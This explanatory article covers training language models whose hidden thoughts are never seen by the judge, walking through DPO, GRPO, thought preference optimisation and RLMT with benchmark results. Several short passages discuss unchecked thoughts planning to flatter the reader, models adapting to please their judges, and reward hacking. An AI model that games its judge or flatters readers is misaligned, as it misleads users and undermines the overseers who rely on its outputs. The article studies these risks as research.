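# Training a model's hidden thoughts when the judge sees only the response

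## Hidden thoughts, visible responses and what the judge sees

Developers can train a language model to write private reasoning before it answers a user, and then improve the model using ratings of its answers. In one widely studied form of this training, the judge rates the answers without seeing the reasoning. The ratings still change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. Researchers want to know how the ratings affect the reasoning and what kind of reasoning results.

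### One request, from prompt to verdict

*Thinking LLMs* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2024) includes a model's output for the request "Write me a poem in the style of neruda". In a few planning notes, the model first wrote that Neruda is passionate and sensual, that he often wrote about love and politics, and that the poem should have something enigmatic in it. It then wrote a fixed phrase announcing the response, followed by a poem about rain in a city at night. The software finds the fixed phrase with a simple text search, cuts the output there, and shows the user only the poem.

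The request is the prompt, written $x$. The notes are the thought, $z$, which papers also call a rationale, a trace or a chain of thought. The poem is the response, $y$. The model itself goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), where it means an agent's rule for choosing actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines it for language models as a probability distribution over the texts that could follow a prompt. For a policy that thinks first, that probability splits into two factors:

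$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Thoughts matter because of the second factor. The policy writes the poem with its notes in context, so settling on a political theme in the notes makes some poems likely and others very unlikely.

During training, the software samples several outputs for the same prompt (Wu and colleagues sampled eight) and separates the hidden thoughts from the response in each. The judge then receives the request and the eight poems, without the thoughts. A judge can be a person, a language model asked for a verdict, or a reward model, a network that gives each response a number.

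### From comparisons to a score

Someone who can't write a poem in the style of Neruda can still say which of two she prefers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments like this are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. One such judgment is called a pairwise preference, and it consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$.

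To get from verdicts to numbers, most of the field relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every response has a score $r$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

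The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If two poems have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring poem a chance of about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter. The model puts all responses on a single scale, so it can't represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair.

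A reward model learns these scores from a large collection of comparisons. In the usual construction, which Lambert sets out, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over the data. The finished model can score poems that no person has compared. Its training pairs usually contain only prompts and responses, so it has not been trained to score planning notes.

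### From scores to a changed policy

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the goal of training in one line:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and over what the policy writes. The policy samples the thought $z$, but $z$ is not an input to the reward $r(x,y)$. The value of a particular thought is the average score of the responses that the policy writes after it.

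Text consists of discrete tokens, so the score cannot be differentiated through the sampled tokens to the parameters. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem by having the policy write an output and the judge score it, then adjusting the parameters to make the tokens of a high-scoring output more probable. REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods in common use, dates from 1992. A token's credit is the share of the signal that raises or lowers its probability. Explaining how credit reaches the tokens of a thought requires a separate derivation.

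Raw scores make a poor signal. If all eight poems score between 5 and 6, every one of them earns a push upwards. Training therefore subtracts a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard method, trains a second network to estimate it. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network and uses the other samples for the same prompt:

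$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four poems score 1, 1, 3 and 3. Their average is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the weaker two get −1 and the stronger two get +1. In the basic version, every token in an output gets that output's number. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs per question to train its math model.

A policy that chases a learned score will eventually find its mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the reason for a penalty on distance from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The developer then maximises

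$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over text that the current policy writes, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. In the GRPO formula the penalty runs over every token of the output. A thought is part of the output, so it has a tether even though it has no judge. Some recent projects leave the penalty out, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, and their thoughts lose that tether.

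Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from the penalised objective, whose exact solution is the reference policy reweighted towards high-scoring responses:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to": the probabilities add up to one only after division by a factor $Z(x)$. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. Solving the equation for the score gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the policy:

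$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start the policy and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and each pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. This can happen even when the chosen response loses probability, provided the rejected one loses more. The updates give the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

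### The thought as a latent variable

The DPO loss asks for the probability of a response given the prompt. A policy that thinks first could have arrived at the same poem by way of many different notes, and the probability of the poem is a sum over all of them:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

This sum is the marginal probability of the response. It has a term for every text that could serve as a thought, so nobody can compute it in full. Researchers either estimate it or avoid it. Wu and colleagues' method, thought preference optimisation, avoids it by having $y_c$ and $y_r$ each include both a thought and its response.

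Statisticians call a quantity like $z$ a latent variable, meaning that it helps produce the data but is not recorded or labeled in them. Bradley-Terry scores are also latent, since a comparison records only the winner, not the scores. A thought is a slightly odd case because the developer stores its full text, and anyone with access can read it. It is latent only in that the training data contain no verdict on it.

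In this field, "hidden" can also mean that a company keeps a model's thoughts from its users, whether or not a judge sees them in training. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted sample reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they couldn't access its real thoughts and had to ask the model for a simulated trace instead. We can't infer from this what any judge read while Google trained the model. A company could also show thoughts to every user after training the model with a judge that scored only responses. Wu and colleagues withhold thoughts from both users and the judge, and note that one could offer users a button to reveal them.

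A model can also reason inside its activations, the arrays of numbers that pass between the layers of the network. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) reserves "latent reasoning" for this. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes such systems as feeding the model's internal state from one step back in as the input to the next, and producing words only for the answer. The appeal is probably capacity, since by the survey's figures a token carries about 15 bits and an internal state of 2,560 numbers carries about 40,960. Models that write out their reasoning also compute a good deal before they write. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that internal states carry information about whether an answer will be correct before the text shows it, so a written thought is at best a partial record. The thoughts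 that Wu and colleagues train are ordinary written words, and are latent in the sense that the judge does not receive them. They chose words partly because models have already learned a great deal of human thinking in that form, and partly because people can inspect the result.

### Why leave the thought unjudged?

Early methods did supervise the reasoning. According to Wu and colleagues, Nye and colleagues (2021) trained a model to write intermediate calculations on a "scratchpad", which required correct calculations to copy. Zelikman and colleagues (2022) removed that requirement with STaR, in which the model writes its own reasoning and training keeps the attempts that end in the right answer. Their Quiet-STaR (2024) needs no questions. It inserts thoughts into ordinary text and rewards those that make the following words easier to predict. Thought preference optimisation, from the same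 year, replaced the known answer with a judge's ranking of responses, so the approach could be used for requests such as the poem. In 2025, Bhaskar and colleagues used online reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores fresh outputs as the policy changes. Wu's and Bhaskar's teams also each trained a direct baseline, a model with the same data, judge and loss that answers without thinking first, to isolate what the thoughts contribute.

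Wu and colleagues hid the thoughts from the judge partly because they knew of no judge that could evaluate them. Building one would be hard because people seldom write down their thinking, and even if human thoughts were collected, it is unclear whether what helps a person would help a language model. They also wanted better responses above all, so they preferred to optimise the responses directly rather than an auxiliary target that might not match that goal.

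The lack of a judge is the weaker part of this case. Process reward models, which score reasoning one step at a time, already existed for mathematics, and *DeepSeekMath* experimented with one. They work where a step is right or wrong, but a plan to "incorporate some enigmatic elements" is neither. The difficulty was therefore real for poems and emails, though a good enough judge of plans would remove it. The argument from the final goal would still hold with such a judge, because a policy rewarded for sensible-looking thoughts may learn to write them whether or not its poems improve. Leaving thoughts unjudged also leaves room for a bad first draft, or a misreading that the model corrects two lines later, which a judge might well mark down.

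The drawback of judging only the response is that nobody checks the thought. Lambert similarly notes that training outcome reward models on whether a final answer is correct does not capture errors in the reasoning. The gap is wider when the judge never sees the thought, because a false belief or a plan to flatter the reader becomes more likely whenever the response that follows it wins.

Wu and colleagues give another example of what a judge can miss. Asked for the smallest breed of dog, one of their trained models drafted an answer in its thought, giving the Chihuahua's average height as 15 to 23 centimetres, then noted that it could add some interesting facts to make the response more engaging. The final response repeats the average and adds that exceptional specimens "can even reach a mere 10 inches (25 cm) in height", which would make them taller than average. A judge could have caught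 this error in the response, but could not have seen the note about being engaging, because the software removes the thought. We can't tell from one example whether the note caused the error.

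## Thought preference optimisation with ranked pairs

Thought preference optimisation starts from a model that already answers well without thinking. Wu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta had tuned to answer users directly. Their paper, *Thinking LLMs*, was released in October 2024 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They had no example thoughts to train on, so they obtained the first ones by adding an instruction to each request. They tried two versions of this instruction.

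The generic thought prompt tells the model that it can write down its thought process before responding, but doesn't specify what the thoughts should contain. The Neruda notes came from a model trained with this prompt. The specific thought prompt, which produced the Chihuahua answer, requires a draft response, an evaluation of that draft, and then the final response. It gives a developer more control over the thoughts, but the developer has to know what kind of thinking helps. Both prompts also specify the wording or tag that must come just before the response.

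Before this training, the model did worse when it wrote out thoughts first. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, it won 24.9% of its comparisons when it answered directly and 17.3% with the generic thought prompt. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's heavy tuning for direct answers. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models in *When Thinking Fails* and also found that explicit reasoning can make models markedly worse at following instructions.

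### From eight samples to one pair

For each instruction, the judge receives eight responses without their thoughts. Wu and colleagues tried two judges, in separate training runs.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model with eight billion parameters. ArmoRM rates each response separately on several qualities, such as honesty, verbosity and safety, and a small additional network weights those qualities according to the request.

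The Self-Taught Evaluator, from *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), is a language model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. It reads two responses, writes a comparison and picks a winner. Eight responses to an instruction make 28 pairs. The software submits each pair in both orders, for a total of 56 verdicts, because such judges tend to favour the response in a particular position.

To turn the verdicts into scores, the software counts how often response $m$ beat response $n$ in the two orders. This count, $B_{mn}$, is 0, 1 or 2. It then looks for the eight scores that maximise

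$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log\sigma(s_m - s_n)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, fitted to eight responses to a single prompt. Wu and colleagues call the results Elo scores, after the chess ratings. If the judge picks whichever response it sees first, each member of the pair wins once and the fit pulls their scores together, but if one response wins in both orders, the fit pushes the scores apart. When a response wins all 14 of its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so it has no finite best score and the software has to stop or cap the calculation somewhere. The procedure comes from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which used it to rank a model's own judgements and gave less weight to wins in the position the judge favoured. Thought preference optimisation leaves out those weights.

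The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen sample and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected sample. The software discards the other six and reattaches the thoughts to these two. DPO then trains the model on the full text of both, so the loss applies to both thought and response tokens.

Whether this is the right loss for a policy with hidden thoughts is a separate mathematical question. In any one pair, the winning thought may have contributed nothing, since a model can write a good poem after vague notes. The method depends on useful thoughts coming before winning responses more often than losing ones over thousands of pairs.

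When all eight responses are about equally good, choosing the best and worst is close to arbitrary, and so is the resulting training signal for the thoughts. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, make a similar objection to rewards based on the response alone. They added a second judge that read the thought and marked it against a checklist written for that request. In tests on five models, this training beat reinforcement learning with a response-only reward by about 8 to 11 percentage points (wins minus losses). GPT-4o wrote the checklists from pairs of better and worse responses, so some of the gain may come from the new information they contained about what a good response needs, rather than from reading the thoughts.

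### Keeping the responses from growing

Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer responses. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes this to longer responses containing more information, which raises their win rate separately from qualities such as correctness. Repeatedly training a model on these judgements makes it steadily wordier. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, one round of training without a correction for length made the direct baseline's responses about 15% longer.

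Before choosing the pair, the software therefore adjusts every score for length:

$$s_k \leftarrow N(s_k) - \rho\,N(l_k), \qquad N(a_k)=\frac{a_k-\text{mean}(a)}{\text{std}(a)}$$

Here $l_k$ is the length of response $k$, and $N$ puts scores and lengths on the same scale by measuring each in standard deviations from the average for that prompt. The constant $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. An invented example with four responses and $\rho=0.5$ shows the effect:

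| Response | Score | Length (characters) | $N$(score) | $N$(length) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2,400 | 1.26 | 1.34 | 0.59 |
| B | 7 | 1,200 | 0.63 | −1.34 | 1.30 |
| C | 5 | 1,600 | −0.63 | −0.45 | −0.41 |
| D | 4 | 2,000 | −1.26 | 0.45 | −1.49 |

On the judge's scores alone, A would be the chosen sample. After the adjustment, the chosen sample is B, which scored one point lower but is half as long. D is the rejected sample in both cases. With these numbers, the choice switches from A to B once $\rho$ passes about 0.24.

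Wu and colleagues usually kept $\rho$ between 0 and 0.5, and picked the smallest value at which the chosen responses were, on average, no longer than the rejected ones. The Self-Taught Evaluator needed a stronger penalty than ArmoRM. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses a simpler rule for the same purpose. It treats all responses near the top score as equally good and chooses the shortest, then rejects the longest of those near the bottom score. If "near" means within a quarter of the range of scores, this rule also picks B and D in the example.

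The penalty applies only to responses, so a long thought costs nothing. The thoughts became shorter during training anyway.

### Format errors and repeated rounds

If the model omits the marker before the response, the software can't separate the thought from the response. Wu and colleagues found that the rate of this error fluctuated during training and was sometimes hard to control, especially with the specific prompt. They added badly formatted outputs to the data as rejected samples, typically no more than 10% in a round.

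An output without the marker can lose however good its response would have been, because the verdict comes from the splitting software rather than the judge. Training therefore directly supervises one thing about a thought, whether it ends properly. During evaluation the team sampled again when an output had a format error, so the benchmark results leave out some of the effect of these failures.

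Each round used 5,000 new instructions. The team trained the model on the resulting pairs for ten epochs and used a separate set of 1,500 prompts to choose which checkpoint to keep. That checkpoint generated the outputs for the next round. The team discarded the pairs from earlier rounds, assuming that a weaker model had written worse examples. They ran at most four rounds, which used a total of 20,000 instructions and 160,000 sampled outputs.

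The repetition matters because each new batch contains thoughts from the current model rather than an earlier version. If training has made short plans more likely, the next round compares short plans with each other.

### Benchmark results

The direct baseline went through the same rounds of training but had no thought prompt. It could still reason inside its response, where the judge would read it. The comparison therefore tests whether a separate hidden thought works better than whatever reasoning a direct answer contains.

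Wu and colleagues tested the models on two public benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The team reported its length-controlled win rate, which is designed to estimate how often a model would win if its responses were as long as its opponent's (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, described as mostly technical problem-solving queries by Arena, an organisation that ranks models by public votes. It compares responses with those of an older GPT-4, and the figures are not corrected for length. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on both benchmarks, so on AlpacaEval 2 it compared the small model's responses with its own.

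| Model | AlpacaEval, win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (seed) | 24.9 | 20.6 |
| Seed with generic thought prompt | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Direct baseline | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Thought preference optimisation | 52.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, for comparison | 34.4 | 46.6 |

Most of the improvement over the seed model came from preference training rather than from thoughts. On AlpacaEval, the direct baseline gained 23.5 points from preference training alone, and the thinking model finished 4.1 points above it. On Arena-Hard, the baseline gained 12.4 points and the thinking model finished 4.3 points above it. The thinking model's lead is more impressive given that, before training, adding thoughts lowered the model's score by 6 to 8 points on each benchmark.

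The last row of the table gives reason for caution about the absolute numbers. AlpacaEval puts the trained 8-billion-parameter model 18 points above a much larger model of the same family, while Arena-Hard puts it 9 points below. Training against a preference judge evidently teaches a model a good deal about pleasing such judges, and AlpacaEval rewards this more than Arena-Hard does. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard's results and human preference rankings. That figure describes the ordering of whole models and doesn't guarantee that a four-point gap between two closely related ones would remain under a different judge.

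The judge is also an old version of GPT-4. *LSC-DPO* (2026) left Arena-Hard out of its main comparison because earlier results relied on that version, and rescored several existing models with GPT-4.1 instead. The 2024 win rates are useful for comparing the thinking model with its own baseline, but they are little help in judging how either would compare with a current model.

Sampling error is another reason for caution. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points on 805 prompts and about 2.2 points on 500. Wu and colleagues report one figure for each setting, without error bars. A four-point lead in a single run would be weak evidence, so it matters whether the lead recurs across rounds and training set-ups.

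### How the lead developed

The best results came from training with ArmoRM on UltraFeedback, which includes instructions written by people. The table gives the win rates for that set-up, with round 0 being the model before training.

| Benchmark | Model | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Direct | 24.9 | 37.6 | 41.1 | 45.2 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | Generic thoughts | 17.3 | 32.8 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 50.2 |
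| AlpacaEval | Specific thoughts | 16.4 | 31.0 | 44.9 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| Arena-Hard | Direct | 20.6 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.2 |
| Arena-Hard | Generic thoughts | 14.1 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 30.8 | 31.8 |
| Arena-Hard | Specific thoughts | 12.4 | 26.6 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 37.3 |

After one round, the thinking models still trailed the baseline on both benchmarks, so a one-round experiment would have missed their later gains. On AlpacaEval, the models with either kind of thought led from round 2 onwards. On Arena-Hard, the model with specific thoughts was level with the baseline in round 2 and clearly ahead only in round 4, while the model with generic thoughts never caught up.

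The headline figures compare each method's best round on each benchmark. The 52.5 on AlpacaEval comes from round 3 and the 37.3 on Arena-Hard from round 4, so no single model achieved both. The baseline's 48.4 and 33.0 also come from different rounds. Within the same round, the specific thoughts led on both benchmarks, but the size of the lead varied a lot. It was 7.3 points on AlpacaEval and 2.0 on Arena-Hard after round 3, and 2.4 and 5.1 after round 4. Before training, the specific thoughts scored 16.4 and 12.4, slightly below the prompted seed's figures in the headline table, which come from the generic prompt.

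Wu and colleagues ran two more comparisons with synthetic instructions written by a larger Llama model. With ArmoRM as judge, generic thoughts beat the baseline on AlpacaEval by 51.1 to 48.1, again taking each method's best round. With the Self-Taught Evaluator, they beat it by 47.6 to 43.6. Thoughts scored higher on AlpacaEval in all four comparisons, by 1.8 to 4.1 points, and this consistent result is better evidence than any single gap.

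Results on Arena-Hard are much less consistent. With the Self-Taught Evaluator, the thinking model peaked at 30.6 in round 2 and then fell to 24.3, while its baseline reached 33.2. With ArmoRM and synthetic instructions, the thinking model led in round 3 but was slightly behind again by round 4. Only the specific prompt gave a clear advantage on this benchmark. One possible explanation is that writing a draft and criticising it suits technical problems better than jotting down a few notes. Another is that the specific prompt led to longer responses than the generic one by the end of training, and Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length.

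It seems unlikely that the thinking models with generic thoughts won merely by writing more text. After one round, their thoughts and responses together averaged about 2,240 characters on the training prompts, while the direct baseline's responses averaged about 2,790. With the specific prompt, the total was higher than the baseline's, at about 3,040.

All of these experiments used models of one size, and Wu and colleagues left larger models to future work. Bhaskar and colleagues later used a different training method and found a lead of similar size, with thinking models trained online beating matched models without thoughts by 1.5 to 4 points on average.

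### Which requests benefited

To find out where thoughts help, Wu and colleagues sorted unused UltraFeedback instructions into 20 categories of 200 each. GPT-4 compared the thinking model's responses with the baseline's, in random order, and gave one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". The win rate was the average of these verdicts, scored as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

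Thoughts produced large gains in language and translation, marketing, and health, which people don't usually consider reasoning tasks. They also helped with math and with research and analysis. The abstract emphasises the gains outside reasoning because earlier work had found that written reasoning helped mainly with math and logic.

The claim about particular categories is less certain than the abstract suggests. With only 200 instructions, the standard error for a category can reach 3.5 points. When the team repeated the test with the Self-Taught Evaluator as judge and 500 instructions per category, the ranking of the categories changed considerably, and it also changed with the thought prompt. They concluded that it was hard to say which categories benefit most, but they named math, language and translation, and reasoning as ones that improved consistently, and did not include marketing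 or health.

The same check also suggested that the models had adapted to their judges. The thinking model did better under the Self-Taught Evaluator when that evaluator had also judged it in training. Some of what the model learns to do in its thoughts may therefore be specific to one judge's preferences.

### Grade-school mathematics

GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems with known answers, so scoring it doesn't need a judge. Wu and colleagues tested the model with the usual prompt, which let the response include working, and in an answer-only mode. In that mode, they told the model to respond with only the number, so any reasoning would have to happen in the thought.

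| Model | Usual prompt, accuracy (%) | Answer-only, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, direct | 79.2 | 69.7 |
| Direct baseline, synthetic instructions, round 4 | 77.6 | 51.3 |
| Seed with thought prompt | 77.1 | 57.2 |
| Generic thoughts, synthetic instructions, round 4 | 78.2 | 21.4 |
| Generic thoughts, UltraFeedback, round 4 | 78.5 | 10.2 |
| Specific thoughts, UltraFeedback, round 4 | 70.6 | 43.4 |

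The seed's 79.2 and the trained baseline's 51.3 come from different prompts, so comparing them would exaggerate the damage from training. In answer-only mode the seed scored 69.7, partly because it ignored the instruction and wrote out sums. The direct baseline scored 18 points less than that after training, and every trained thinking model scored lower than the direct baseline. With the usual prompt most scores barely moved, but the specific-thought model, which had done best on both benchmarks, fell to 70.6.

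Wu and colleagues explain that their set-up wasn't suited to math. Only 2.2% of the training instructions were mathematical, about 110 in each round of 5,000, and other researchers had seen similar declines after general preference training. They suggest adding more math and a judge that can check the answers. The set-up plausibly explains why the models didn't improve, but not why generic thoughts did so much worse than the direct baseline in answer-only mode after training on the same kind of instructions. Perhaps the thoughts had become short plans that left the arithmetic to the response, where answer-only mode didn't allow it.

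The results also seem to conflict with the category comparison, in which judges preferred the thinking model's answers on math requests. Both findings can be true, because UltraFeedback's requests differ from GSM8K's problems. But on GSM8K, where answers can be checked, the thoughts brought no clear gain in accuracy, though there were individual successes. In one problem, the thinking model doubted its draft answer of \$288 and gave the correct \$160, while the direct model answered \$288.

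In an earlier paper, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) also trained on pairs of sampled reasoning over repeated rounds, but their training signal included the known answers to math problems. They raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat from 55.6% to 81.6%, and found it crucial to add a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen sample. Wu and colleagues tried that term for one round and got 31.6% on AlpacaEval, against 32.0% without it, so its absence probably doesn't explain their own math results. The known answers are a more likely reason for the difference in math results, though Pang's team also used a much larger model with more room to improve.

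## Online reinforcement learning with a reward model

Much recent work on training models to reason depends on known answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy writes a long thought and then a response, and it earns a reward only if the response matches the answer to a math problem or passes the tests for a program. Bhaskar and colleagues found that such training does little to improve responses to everyday requests like drafting an email or planning meals. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems alone, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 29.7% to 28.5%.

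They therefore kept the long thoughts and replaced the answer check with a reward model, and called the method reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). The quantity that training tries to raise changes in one place:

$$\text{RLVR:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\big] \qquad\qquad \text{RLMT:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}$ equals 1 when the response matches the known answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback also maximises $r(x,y)$, but its policy does not write a thought. RLMT needs prompts and a reward model, but no reference answers.

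### One training step

Bhaskar and colleagues used 7,560 prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. At each step of the GRPO version, the policy writes eight outputs for each of 64 prompts. The software removes the thoughts, and a reward model called Skywork-Reward scores each of the 512 responses. GRPO then favours the outputs that score above the average for their prompt. Training lasted 120 steps, about one pass through the prompts.

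Thought preference optimisation kept only the best and worst of every eight outputs and drew fresh outputs at most four times. GRPO learns from all eight and is online, meaning that it draws new outputs from the current policy at every step. The team also tried PPO, which is online too, and a version of DPO that sampled eight outputs per prompt once, before training began.

### Getting a model to think first

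Neither the base models nor the instruct models in these experiments write a separate plan by default. A base model has only learned to continue text, and an instruct model has had further training to answer users directly. Bhaskar and colleagues addressed this in two ways.

The warm start used about 6,000 other prompts. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a detailed plan as a simulated thought, then a response. It was told not to mention in the plan that anyone had asked for one. The smaller model then learned to reproduce both texts.

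In the "zero" variant, reinforcement learning starts directly from a base model, without any examples. The model receives a fixed preamble describing an assistant that plans inside one pair of tags and responds inside another. Any useful habit of thought therefore has to come from the base model or the reward.

### Matched pairs

Every thinking model has a direct baseline with the same starting model, prompts, reward model and algorithm. For the warm start, the baseline learned from the same Gemini responses with the plans deleted. The team reported 40 training runs across two model families, Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The main results contain 18 pairs, from six starting points and three algorithms.

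The chat score averages three benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of Arena-Hard, and WildBench. The first two work much as they did in the earlier experiments, but with newer judges. WildBench has 1,024 user prompts, each with a checklist. Its judge compares a response with one from GPT-4 and scores it from −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better). The table shows average chat scores before and after GRPO.

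| Starting model | Direct, before | Thinking, before | Direct, after | Thinking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama instruct, warm start | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen instruct, warm start | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama base, warm start | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen base, warm start | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama base, zero | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen base, zero | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

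The thinking model led in all six pairs after GRPO, by 3.3 to 8.2 points. With DPO and PPO, it led in eleven of twelve pairs and tied in the other at 25.2. These results were much more consistent than those from thought preference optimisation, where it led on Arena-Hard only intermittently.

The "before" columns show that the thinking versions of both warm-started base models already led the direct versions before any reinforcement learning. The lead then shrank from 4.4 to 3.3 points for Llama and from 6.8 to 3.7 for Qwen, because the reward improved the direct models slightly more than the thinking ones. The thinking models' lead came from imitating Gemini's plans.

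The zero runs, in which the thinking models had no example thoughts to copy, are better evidence that scoring the response can train the thought. These models started slightly behind and finished more than five points ahead. Llama instruct also gained nearly all of its lead during reinforcement learning.

The size of these leads depends partly on how the benchmarks are scaled. WildBench has a 200-point range and the other two benchmarks have 100-point ranges, so WildBench counts double in the average. Halving the WildBench scores reduces the lead for Llama without a warm start from 5.8 points to 3.8.

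The best thinking model averaged 54.1 across the three chat benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark, compared with 53.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 32.1 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The direct baseline averaged 47.8, so most of the lead over the larger Llama came from preference training and a smaller part from thinking, as in the earlier experiments.

### Where thinking didn't help

MMLU-Redux is a corrected set of 5,700 general-knowledge questions. After GRPO, the thinking model scored lower on it than its baseline in four of the six pairs. The gap was largest for the warm-started Qwen base model, which scored 67.3 against its baseline's 72.8. The other three gaps were under two points.

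Other algorithms could do much worse. With DPO and no warm start, the thinking Llama fell to 14.5, while its baseline reached 47.3. Guessing among four options would score about 25, so the scoring software probably couldn't read many of the model's answers.

On MATH-500, a set of hard math problems, the thinking and direct models usually scored within a point of each other under GRPO. The exception was Llama instruct, where the direct baseline scored 50.6 and the thinking model 45.2. Thinking also lowered the warm-started Llama base model's creative writing score by about three points, though it raised the score in the other five pairs.

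The training most clearly harmed precise instruction following, in both kinds of model. IFEval tests simple constraints such as "do not use commas". Llama instruct scored 75.6 on it before this training, 61.2 after GRPO without thoughts and 57.1 after GRPO with them. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response obeyed such a rule. If so, a thought that carefully checks for commas does not raise the reward.

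They make a similar argument about knowledge and math. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to teach a model new facts, and their reward model had been trained mostly on general chat. To test a different reward, they trained the warm-started Llama base model on an equal mixture of chat and math prompts. The thinking model then beat the non-thinking model by 2.6 points on MATH-500, compared with 0.6 after chat training alone, but its AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 52.3% to 39.0%.

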